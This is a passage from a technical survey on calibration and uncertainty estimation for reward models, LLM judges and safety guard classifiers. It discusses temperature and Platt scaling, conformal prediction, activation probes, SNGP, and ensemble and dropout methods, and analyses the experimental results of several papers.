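The simplest model, temperature scaling, uses only the classifier's logit, which is its raw score before the logistic function. It divides every logit by the same number T. A logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. With T = 2 the logit becomes 1.5, which gives 0.82. Engineers choose the T that minimises the log loss on labelled examples kept out of training. Because T is the same for all cases, scaling doesn't change their ranking or any verdict. The Laplace correction also shrinks the margin, but by a factor that depends on the case.

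Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one and returns σ(a·logit + b). The shift b can correct a classifier that leans towards one class, which temperature cannot do. It can also change verdicts and their order of confidence. For example, a text with a logit of 1 is rated 73% unsafe, and a text with a logit of −1.5 is rated 82% safe. With a = 1 and b = 1, the first becomes 88% unsafe and the second only 62% safe, so the first verdict is now more confident. For a reward model, b should be zero, since swapping the two answers only flips the sign of the margin.

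Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of a correct verdict never falls as the score rises, not that it follows a logistic curve. Suppose three equal groups of verdicts, in order of score, are right 60%, 80% and 70% of the time. The last two are out of order, so the method averages them and returns 60%, 75% and 75%. It can fit any rising curve, but with few labels its steps reflect noise.

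Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, found that temperature scaling often did little to improve language models' class probabilities, while scaling with a shift did significantly better. They also found that the calibration map needs separate data, because fitting it to the examples used to fine-tune the model added nothing to fine-tuning alone.

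### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single probability with a set or interval that contains the true answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a judge rates summaries and a developer wants an interval that contains the human rating 90% of the time, so the permitted error rate α is 0.1. The split version works as follows:

1. Collect n cases that have both a judge's rating and a human rating, and that played no part in training.
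2. Compute the error of each, for example the absolute difference between the two ratings.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With n = 99, this is the 90th. Call it q.
4. For a new case, return the judge's rating plus or minus q.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable, then its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore at least 90%. The argument doesn't depend on the judge's quality or the shape of the error distribution, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) lists this as one of the method's advantages for evaluating language models.

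Exchangeability is still a strong condition. If the new prompts come from a harder subject, their errors will tend to rank near the top. If 40% of them exceed q, the interval will contain the human rating only 60% of the time, and this can't be detected from the output. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so a 90% interval could hold for 99% of easy summaries and 60% of hard ones. In the version above, every interval has the same width. To make the width vary, engineers divide each error by an estimate of that case's uncertainty, which the conformal method doesn't supply. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the width of conformal intervals to measure a judge's uncertainty.

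*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) applied the method to judges that rate summaries from 1 to 5. Coverage met its target at every level tested, but the sets were large. When Llama-3.1-70B rated coherence, sets with a 90% target contained an average of 3.04 of the five possible ratings, and sets with a 95% target contained 4.29. A set that includes ratings 2 to 4 is of little use in deciding whether a summary is good.

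For a judge that compares two answers, the set contains A, B or both. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) treats a set with both answers as a signal to ask a person. Such a set always contains the right answer, so ordinary coverage can hide errors among the verdicts that the judge keeps. If half the cases go to a person, 90% coverage overall permits a 20% error rate among the rest. *SCOPE* (2026) instead bounds the error rate among accepted verdicts. It queries the judge with the answers in both orders, combines the two probabilities, and sets the acceptance threshold on labelled data. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends guarantees for pairs to larger groups of candidate answers.

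The usefulness of all these methods depends on the underlying score, because a score that ranks cases badly leads to wide intervals or frequent deferrals. In an experiment in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), a small model decided which inputs a simpler predictor could safely handle, with a conformal threshold to limit the harm. Recalibrating the small model's scores cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.215 to 0.066 on average over 35 datasets, but the share of inputs it could pass on stayed at 24.3%, because a larger share would have required better ranking.

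### Safety classifiers

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested score maps on nine open safety classifiers built from language models. These guard models output "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability comes from the logits of those two words. Six classify users' prompts, and all nine classify a model's responses. Most were overconfident, with most of their predictions above 90% confidence. Even the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge).

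Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many safe ones worded like unsafe ones, then applied it to every other dataset. Averaged over the six prompt guards, ECE fell from 15.6% to 11.1% on XSTest, but on the other six prompt datasets it barely changed, from 22.0% to 22.1%. For responses, average ECE over all nine guards fell from 21.3% to 19.8%, although calibration worsened for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. A temperature fitted to 100 examples from the target dataset's training data reduced the error more than the XSTest temperature did.

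They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. Engineers run the guard on an empty input, such as a single space, and divide later probabilities by the ones it returns, on the theory that these should be equal and any difference is bias. On prompts, this helped most guards, but WildGuard's average error rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction shifts every logit by about 5.3 towards "unsafe". Its ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on two datasets of only unsafe prompts, but rose from 34% to 59% on OpenAI's moderation data, where most prompts are safe. Good calibration on one dataset can therefore result from a bias that happens to match its share of unsafe texts.

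Newer guards vary widely in how well calibrated they are. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single temperature reduced one guard's ECE from an already low 4.3% to 1.5%. Another guard, which wrote out its reasoning first, gave scores of practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. Temperature scaling could not have given developers a usable threshold for this guard, because no increasing function can separate equal scores. When at most 1% of harmless content could be blocked, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content it catches). *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested but had less reliable confidence. Qwen3Guard made many more errors at over 90% confidence than the best-calibrated guard.

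### Linear probes on LLM judges

Judges that reason before their verdict have a similar problem, since the written reasoning largely settles what the verdict token will be. A probe can use the activations behind the verdict as well. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu and colleagues at Meta took the judge's activations at the last token, h, and trained a linear model to predict whether the verdict was right:

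c = wᵀh + b, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

They minimised the Brier score, which is the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If verdicts with activations h are right with probability q, the expected loss is lowest at c = q, so the probe's output estimates that probability. They took h from a middle layer (layer 16 for Llama 8B and layer 32 for Llama 70B), which worked best in validation. The probe has one weight per activation, or about 8,000 for Llama 70B.

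The training data were 4,000 verdicts from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for reward models. Half came from PPE Correctness, where one answer in each pair is objectively right (in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following), and half from PPE Preference, where people chose between answers. The judges were Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, a version of each fine-tuned for judging (J1), and two mixture-of-experts models, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B. The judges were prompted to mention any doubts in their reasoning, so the probe could also use hedging words.

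Radharapu and colleagues compared the probe with verbalised confidence, where the judge writes a number from 0 to 100, and with two methods that run the judge ten times and measure how often the verdicts agree. The probe needs only one run, which saves about 90% of the compute relative to repeated runs but nothing relative to verbalised confidence. They measured ECE and the Kuiper statistic, which tracks how far over- or underconfidence accumulates across verdicts sorted by confidence. For both, lower is better. The results for Llama 70B (Kuiper / ECE) were:

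| Dataset | Verbalised | Majority of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.135 / 0.131 | 0.215 / 0.202 | 0.017 / 0.025 |
| PPE Preference | 0.123 / 0.121 | 0.234 / 0.223 | 0.040 / 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.152 / 0.145 | 0.238 / 0.224 | 0.062 / 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.035 / 0.045 | 0.040 / 0.041 | 0.065 / 0.067 |

The probe was not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, it had the lowest ECE for all six dense judges. On RewardBench, which is much easier and consists largely of chat, it was worse than verbalised confidence for all six, sometimes much worse. For the J1 version of Llama 8B, verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.007 and the probe 0.190. Repeated runs also did slightly better than the probe for Qwen 32B on PPE Preference.

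These comparisons favour the probe, because it had 4,000 labelled verdicts and the other methods had none. A fairer test would use the same labels to fit a score map to the verbalised confidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar comparison, applying Platt scaling to every method. A linear probe still had the best Brier score, at 0.184, but the best confidence signal from the model's output was close behind at 0.187. The output-based signals generally overtook the probes on ECE.

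Probes were also only slightly better than verbalised confidence at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. Radharapu and colleagues measured how often a right verdict on JudgeBench received higher confidence than a wrong one (the AUROC), where chance is 50%. The probe reached 58.1% for Llama 70B and 71.2% for Qwen 32B, against 58.0% and 69.2% for verbalised confidence. Using the probability of the output tokens as the confidence score gave about 51.5% for both judges, which is close to chance.

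Other studies also provide evidence that activations contain information missing from the verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), probes trained on a few labels picked the better answer more often than the judge did on all eight benchmarks tested, by 12 percentage points on average. The gain closely tracked a measure of surface confounding in the benchmarks, so part of it may come from patterns specific to each benchmark. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained probes to predict, before the verdict, whether swapping the two answers would change it. Probes trained on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, without adaptation. Running the judge in both orders reveals these flips without hand labelling, but it misses errors where the judge gives the same wrong verdict both times.

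### Why the probes lose on RewardBench

Radharapu and colleagues argue that the probes lose on RewardBench because they are conservative. Reducing overconfidence hurts them on easy datasets, where a judge's high confidence happens to be nearly right, but is desirable in fields such as medicine and law. A simpler explanation is that the probes carry over the judge's error rate from their training set. Llama 70B was right on about 66% of the PPE mix and 89% of RewardBench, so a probe fitted to the 66% rate would be underconfident on RewardBench without being cautious in general.

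Their published accuracies allow a rough test. Imagine a rule that gives every verdict the same confidence, equal to the judge's accuracy on the training mix. Its ECE on a new dataset is just the difference between the two accuracies. The table compares this rule with the probes, assuming that the five parts of PPE Correctness had equal weight in training:

| Judge | RewardBench: constant | RewardBench: probe | JudgeBench: constant | JudgeBench: probe |
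|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.17 | 0.145 | 0.02 | 0.119 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.24 | 0.190 | 0.05 | 0.135 |
| Llama 70B | 0.23 | 0.067 | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.25 | 0.140 | 0.03 | 0.074 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.21 | 0.106 | 0.07 | 0.059 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.22 | 0.128 | 0.06 | 0.048 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.23 | 0.192 | 0.11 | 0.126 |
| Llama Scout | 0.08 | 0.088 | 0.04 | 0.077 |

On RewardBench, the probes' average ECE is 0.13, against 0.21 for the constant. The probes' confidence rose on this easier dataset, but only by about a third of what was needed. On JudgeBench, the constant has the lower ECE for six of the eight judges. Most judges were about as accurate there as on the training mix, so a method can be well calibrated on JudgeBench without distinguishing between individual verdicts. ECE is slightly biased against the probes here, because they spread a few hundred verdicts over several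 bins, each with sampling noise, while the constant uses only one.

The mathematics questions in PPE are a better test of whether the probe is generally conservative. Qwen 32B judged 95.6% of them correctly, an even higher rate than on RewardBench, and the probe's ECE was only 0.032. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the probe's average confidence must have been at least 92%. A generally conservative probe would have been underconfident here too. The probe seems to have learned from mathematics questions in its training set that this judge is reliable on them, while on RewardBench's unfamiliar material its confidence seems to have fallen back towards the overall average.

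The choice of loss function has a similar effect. Replacing the Brier score with cross-entropy lowered the Llama 70B probe's ECE from 0.120 to 0.065 on RewardBench but raised it from 0.062 to 0.218 on JudgeBench. This would happen if cross-entropy made the probe more confident everywhere. It may also be an artefact, because the paper uses the probe's raw output as its confidence. A probe trained with cross-entropy outputs a logit, and clipping that to the range from 0 to 1 would turn every probability above 0.73 into a confidence of 1. The exact figures also depend on details of the set-up, since the Brier-trained probe in this experiment had nearly twice the RewardBench error reported for Llama 70B in the main results.

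If the probes carry over an error rate from training, they are no safer than other methods in medicine or law, and they would be overconfident on questions harder than those they were trained on. Correcting this would take few labels. With 200 labelled verdicts from the new source, a developer can estimate an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about two percentage points. That is enough to shift the probe's average confidence to the right level, though this shift would not improve how it ranks the verdicts.

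### Distance from labelled examples

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, used labels differently to estimate confidence in a reward model. They built MRMBench, a set of answers labelled for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of frozen reward models to test how well each quality could be predicted from them. For the best model in their main comparison, the classifiers were right on 79.6% of the easier two-way labels. They then trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. Reward models whose embeddings better predicted the qualities produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8 for every quality. However, the ten models were trained on different amounts of preference data, which could have improved both the classifiers' accuracy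 and the policies.

Wang and colleagues grouped the embeddings of labelled answers by quality and label and computed the centre of each group. They estimated confidence in a new answer's reward from the distance between the answer's embedding and the nearest centre. They reasoned that if this distance is large, the reward is based on none of the known qualities and deserves less trust. During reinforcement learning, they discarded every answer whose distance exceeded 140, a threshold specific to the scale of their model's embeddings.

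GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with those of a baseline:

| Training method | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 57.4% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| Random discards, same number | 54.3% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| Discards by distance | 62.5% | 9.9% | 27.6% |

Discarding by distance gave the most wins. Most of its gain over ordinary training came from turning ties into wins, while losses hardly changed. Each method was trained only once, so part of the difference may be chance. The labels also describe the answers rather than the reward model's mistakes. Distance to the nearest centre measures how familiar an answer is, much as a Gaussian process does, and an answer can lie close to the "helpful" centre and still get the wrong reward.

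### Labels that resemble deployment

Score maps, conformal thresholds and probes all need labelled cases that resemble those in deployment. Labelling can be slow, since an expert may need ten minutes to check a judge's verdict on one difficult medical answer. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work where nobody can establish the right verdict, and that retraining the judge may mean retraining the probe.

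Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, measured this dependence in a related setting, where probes predict whether a language model's own answer is correct. They compared 19 kinds of input to the probe, including embeddings, attention patterns and output probabilities, on seven datasets. Embeddings were among the best inputs when training and test questions came from the same dataset, but they lost much of that advantage on other datasets, especially when the type of task changed, for example from open questions to multiple choice. Some compact summaries, such as the highest token probabilities, kept more of their performance. Larger probes usually transferred worse, which suggests that they had fitted patterns specific to one dataset.

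Defenders of this view reply that a probe needs few labels. Srey and colleagues found that performance became useful at about 128 to 256 labelled examples and improved only modestly after that. At ten minutes each, 256 labels would take an expert about 43 hours. Simple probes suit such small samples. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples per subject, logistic regression was better calibrated than small neural networks in every subject tested.

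A developer can also start with a probe trained on public benchmarks and adapt it later. Srey and colleagues trained probes on their seven datasets and applied them, without further labels, to individual claims in long texts on subjects such as people, cities and films. On average, these probes were competitive with probes trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies and with methods that generate five answers per question. But they were close to chance in some subjects, and a developer would need labels to identify which ones.

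Another language model can supply the labels more cheaply. In the same study, probes trained on an LLM's labels did better than probes trained on labels from word overlap with a reference answer. But Srey and colleagues also treated LLM labels as the truth, which may have favoured the probes trained on them. If the labelling model shares a judge's biases, it will mark the resulting mistakes as correct, and the probe will learn to be confident in them. Labels also go out of date when a policy trains against the judge, because each update changes the answers the judge grades.

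## Third view: the model must be trained for uncertainty

Probabilistic heads and probes both use the embedding as it is. Advocates of the third view doubt that an ordinary reward model's embedding contains what these methods need, for two reasons. First, training may map different texts to almost the same embedding, and then no head can tell them apart. Second, comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, so the spread of an answer's reward across plausible models may carry little information about which answer is better.

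### Feature collapse

A network can predict its training labels well while discarding everything those labels don't depend on. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that discarding information can even improve accuracy on the training distribution, because spurious correlations are useful there.

In the two-axis example, the Laplace approximation gave a high uncertainty for the difference (1, 3) because the answers differed by 3 along an axis with no training comparisons. If training had shrunk the second entry of the embeddings a hundredfold, the difference would be (1, 0.03). The standard deviation of the margin would fall from 3.0 to about 0.1, and the averaged probability would rise from 0.72 to 0.88, as if the pair resembled the training comparisons. An engineer who knew how much that entry normally varies could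 rescale it before fitting the head. But if training had reduced the entry to zero, it couldn't be recovered from the embeddings.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues demonstrate this in two dimensions in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). They trained a classifier on two clusters of points and tracked where it placed a grid of unrelated points. An ordinary network squeezed the plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed among one cluster's embeddings. A network with constrained layers kept the points' relative distances.

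They also tested two existing methods that put a Gaussian process on a network's embeddings. The networks learned to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, then had to distinguish them from pictures of house numbers. Without constraints, one method classified 93.6% of the photographs correctly but did no better than chance at distinguishing them from house numbers (AUROC 0.498), which shows that high accuracy doesn't rule out collapse. Adding constraints raised its AUROC to 0.959 and the other method's from 0.876 to 0.958.

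These figures probably overstate the danger for reward models. The unconstrained networks also had an older architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference. Both methods train the network and the Gaussian process together, and van Amersfoort and colleagues prove that this joint objective itself encourages collapse. Unlike the ordinary preference loss, it includes a penalty that is smallest when embeddings bunch together or line up.

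Defenders of frozen embeddings can also reply that a reward model starts out as a language model. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text requires far more information than predicting which answer people prefer, so the embedding may retain much that isn't needed to predict preferences. Postels and colleagues list extra training tasks, such as reconstructing the input, as a separate remedy for collapse, and pretraining on text may work similarly. How much of this information survives preference training has to be measured separately, because a reward model's accuracy doesn't show it.

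### Why bounded layers preserve distance

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy called the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It constrains the network during training and replaces its head with an approximate Gaussian process.

They begin by asking what a model should predict if the labels outside the region covered by its training data could be anything. For a yes-or-no label, they prove that the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is

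p = q · p_model + (1 − q) · 0.5,

where q is the probability that the input comes from the familiar region. If the model gives 0.88 and q is 0.4, the best prediction is 0.65. A model therefore needs some measure of familiarity, and SNGP uses distance from the training data. The worst-case assumption is conservative. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of the method, acknowledges that a new input may be related closely enough to known ones for a less cautious prediction to make sense.

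To preserve distance, SNGP relies on residual blocks, the units of most modern networks. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x instead of replacing it. Suppose the correction changes by at most α times as much as the input does, with α below 1. It can then cancel at most a share α of the difference between two inputs x and x′, which gives

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

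The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from moving the embedding far. The two factors become (1 − α)^L and (1 + α)^L over L blocks.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the algorithm estimates the norm of each constrained weight matrix and scales down any matrix whose norm exceeds a limit c, bringing the norm to c.

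The guarantee is weak. With 12 blocks and α = 0.95, distances could still shrink to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of their original size or grow 3,000-fold. Liu and colleagues recommend values of c between 0.95 and 1 for the dense layers of a transformer. For their image network they set c to 6, because tighter limits on convolutional layers reduced accuracy. The lower bound no longer applies when c is above 1, although they note that the algorithm controls the true norm of convolutional layers only imprecisely. If spectral normalisation works, it is because of how trained networks typically behave, which the theorem doesn't establish.

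The theorem covers the vectors of all the tokens taken together, but a reward model reads only the last token's vector. Two answers often end with the same end-of-text token, so their last vectors start out nearly identical. Any information that distinguishes the answers has to reach that position through the corrections g. Even if the full set of vectors preserves distance perfectly, the last vector can be the same for both answers.

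The choice of distance matters too. Postels and colleagues note that spectral normalisation corresponds to ordinary Euclidean distance, and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for complex inputs. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a medical answer barely moves its token vectors but could make the answer dangerous, while a harmless paraphrase moves almost all of them. A reward model needs to be very sensitive to some small changes, but the upper bound limits that sensitivity.

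### From distance to confidence

Fitting an exact Gaussian process to a large training set takes too much computation, so SNGP approximates one with the kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). It uses random Fourier features, which turn an embedding h into a list of D numbers:

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b).

The entries of W are random draws from a standard Gaussian, and those of b are random angles between 0 and 2π. Neither W nor b changes during training. The features work because a product of two cosines equals half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. In the inner product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′), the random angles in b cancel from the differences and make the cosines of the sums average out to zero. This leaves the average of cos(w · (h − h′)) over the rows w of W, and for Gaussian w its expected value is exactly exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). With 1,024 features, the number in Liu and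 colleagues' experiments, the approximation is typically off by two or three hundredths.

The model's output before any correction is g(h) = φ(h)ᵀβ, where β is a list of weights. This makes the head a logistic regression on φ, so the Laplace approximation applies as before. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses SNGP in a pairwise preference model, with one embedding h for the prompt and both answers. After two epochs of training (passes through the data), a third pass with all weights frozen computes

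Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ σ(gᵢ)(1 − σ(gᵢ)) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where τ is the strength of the prior and the sum runs over the training comparisons. The final output is

p = g(h) / u, with u = √(1 + λφ(h)ᵀΣφ(h)).

When λ = π/8, this is the Laplace correction for preference margins, with φ(h) replacing the difference between two embeddings. The paper treats λ as an adjustable scale. If g is 2 and u is 1.45, the margin falls to 1.38 and the preference probability falls from 0.88 to 0.80.

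The cosine features avoid the linear head's overconfidence far from the data. They always have a length of about 1, and the features of an embedding far from every training point are nearly orthogonal to those of the training points. The variance at such an embedding therefore stays close to the prior value 1/τ.

This holds only if there are enough features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a head with a finite number of random features is a linear model, so with enough data its uncertainty shrinks everywhere, including in regions without data. In their one-dimensional test, SNGP was very uncertain in a gap between the training points after 1,000 examples, but after a million it was as certain there as elsewhere.

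For a rough estimate of how this could affect a reward model, suppose it has 1,024 features, τ is 1, and the comparisons have an average weight σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) of 0.1. If the comparisons spread evenly over the features, an unfamiliar pair has a variance of about 0.6 after 7,000 comparisons but only about 0.01 after a million. Van Amersfoort and colleagues avoid the problem by summarising the training data with a small set of representative points, which preserves the behaviour of a true Gaussian process.

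### What an engineer could add to a frozen network

Most of SNGP's head can be fitted post hoc. Given stored embeddings, an engineer can draw W and b, fit β by logistic regression and compute Σ in one pass. To leave the deployed scores unchanged, the engineer can report only u from the new head, next to the original score. Freezing the network also makes the computation of Σ more consistent, because the embeddings stay fixed while the covariance accumulates. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* says that they strictly should, though letting them change in the last epoch made no significant difference in practice.

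For a reward model that scores answers separately, the difference φ(z⁺) − φ(z⁻) can replace φ(h). This keeps a separate score for each answer and gives a variance for the margin between any two answers.

Spectral normalisation cannot be added after training. Scaling down a finished network's weight matrices would change its embeddings and scores, and the network would need retraining to recover its accuracy.

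Joint training also lets the network adapt the scale of its embeddings to the kernel. With a frozen network, the engineer has to set the scale. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, distances to the nearest group of labelled answers could exceed 140, where the kernel above is effectively zero. Nearly every new answer would look equally unfamiliar unless the engineer first divided the embeddings by a typical distance between them.

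Training a reward model with SNGP from the start lowers its accuracy only slightly. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* compared an SNGP model with an ordinary pairwise model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The SNGP model was right on 79.3% of validation pairs, against 80.1% for the ordinary model, a gap of about three pairs out of 352. On two public benchmarks, its accuracy was 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points lower. The paper normalised only the linear output layer in each transformer block. The other matrices in a block can still stretch distances, so the theorem doesn't cover this model. The paper also used u to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge.

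### Evidence for and against distance-aware features

Liu and colleagues tested each part of SNGP separately on BERT, a small language model. It learned to sort requests to a chatbot into 150 categories and also had to recognise 1,500 requests that belonged to none of them. In the results below, averaged over ten runs, AUROC measures how often an out-of-scope request received higher uncertainty than a normal one, and ECE covers both kinds of request:

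| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.897 | 0.024 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.922 | 0.037 |
| Gaussian process head only | 0.941 | 0.075 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 | 0.014 |

The head alone provided about 60% of SNGP's improvement in AUROC, which supports the view that unconstrained embeddings contain much of the necessary information. But it also tripled the calibration error, and only full SNGP improved on ordinary BERT by both measures. Similarly, on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, either part alone raised ECE from 0.153 to between 0.17 and 0.18, while full SNGP reduced it to 0.090.

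An ensemble of ten separately trained models had about the same calibration error as SNGP in both tests (0.013 on chatbot requests and 0.087 on corrupted photographs) but took five to six times as long to run. Even the version without normalisation trained its network together with the new head, so none of these experiments measures how well the head would work on a network that was already trained and frozen.

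Postels and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion after comparing SNGP and several related methods with ensembles on increasingly corrupted images and on street scenes in which the model had to label every pixel. SNGP and the related methods detected out-of-distribution images well, but their uncertainty was poorly calibrated as conditions shifted. Some of the constraints these methods impose correlated only weakly with either detection or calibration.

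The disagreement may partly come from different measures. Liu and colleagues report ECE, while Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how well uncertainty tracks a model's performance on shifted data, which is closer to discrimination. Postels and colleagues also argue that a method can detect unfamiliar inputs without using any information about the model that makes the predictions. A reward model may score some unfamiliar answers well and some familiar ones badly, so a measure of familiarity could do well on out-of-distribution tests but predict the reward model's errors poorly.

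Even when SNGP works as intended, it trains only one network, so it can't show how a differently trained network would represent the same text. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly criticize last-layer methods in general for leaving out uncertainty about the features.

### Letting the representation vary

If the features themselves are uncertain, one remedy is to train several versions of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters to train for each version. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 17 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% as many. In a LoRA ensemble, each member has its own adapters throughout the network and its own head. The same text therefore gets a different embedding in each member, and the standard deviation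 of the members' rewards measures uncertainty.

The original weights remain available, so a company could keep its deployed model's score and use the ensemble only for uncertainty. But that uncertainty would describe the newly trained models, which may not share the deployed model's mistakes. A five-member ensemble also needs five forward passes for each answer.

Members can also be too similar to be useful. LoRA adapters usually start at zero, so all members begin as the same network, and training on the same comparisons tends to make them discard the same information. Gillis and Trappenberg cite research showing that members of BatchEnsemble, another method in which small matrices modify shared weights, behave almost identically and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. They also report that implicit weight sharing in large models can make nominally independent members behave like far fewer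 models. LoRA adapters can change a network more than BatchEnsemble's rank-one factors do, so the BatchEnsemble result is only indirect evidence against LoRA ensembles. Laplace-LoRA replaces the ensemble with a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a single adapter.

Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's activations to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, runs the same text several times through one set of weights, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. In theory, this approximates sampling from a posterior over the network's weights.

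The approximation is poor when only the last layer uses dropout. Suppose a linear head loses each entry of its input with probability ρ, and the surviving entries are scaled up to keep the average reward the same. If the head reads the difference d between two embeddings, the variance of the margin is

ρ/(1 − ρ) · Σᵢ θᵢ²dᵢ².

In the two-axis example, the head is (2, 0). With ρ = 0.1, dropout gives the differences (1, 0) and (1, 3) the same variance, 0.44, because the second weight is zero. The Laplace approximation, in contrast, gives the familiar pair, (1, 0), a standard deviation of 0.1 and the pair along the unfamiliar axis, (1, 3), a standard deviation of 3.0. The dropout variance depends on the number of comparisons only through the fitted weights, so more data would not necessarily reduce it.

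Dropout throughout the network is more informative because it also changes the embeddings. However, Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the sampled networks all lie close to the trained one, so their spread tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The dropout rate also determines the size of the estimated uncertainty, but developers usually choose it to prevent overfitting.

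The dropout method in *RewardUQ* fine-tunes the whole language model but applies dropout only just before the layer that computes word probabilities, so all samples share the same representation of the text. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's implicit reward for an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and under the original model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

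### Rewards that shift with the prompt

The term that depends only on the prompt leads to the other objection, which applies even if the embeddings preserve every distance. Suppose two reward models score the same pair of answers:

| | First answer | Second answer | Margin | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Model B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

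The models agree completely about what raters will prefer, but an ensemble of them would report a standard deviation of 3.5 for each reward. Intervals of one standard deviation either side of the average rewards, 3.5 and 2.5, would allow a preference probability anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.9997.

The shift can differ for every prompt, so subtracting one constant from all of a model's rewards does not remove it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* argues that even with infinite preference data, training could return any of the equivalent reward functions. This makes it hard to choose a sensible prior over them. The paper concludes that uncertainty estimation needs pairwise models, because the preference between two answers is uniquely determined wherever there is enough data.

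Scoring answers in pairs takes much more computation than scoring them separately. The paper trains a policy on groups of four answers per prompt and scores every pair in both orders, which takes 12 passes through the network instead of four. Groups of 16 answers would take 240 passes instead of 16. Each pairwise pass also processes two answers rather than one.

The objection is correct about the variance of a single reward, but it doesn't rule out models that score answers separately. One can instead compute the variance of the margin, in which the covariance between the two rewards cancels the shared shift. In the example, each variance is 12.5 and so is the covariance, so the margin's variance is 12.5 + 12.5 − 2 × 12.5 = 0. For an ensemble, this means subtracting the two rewards within each model before measuring the spread across models. The Laplace standard deviation s is already the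 standard deviation of a margin.

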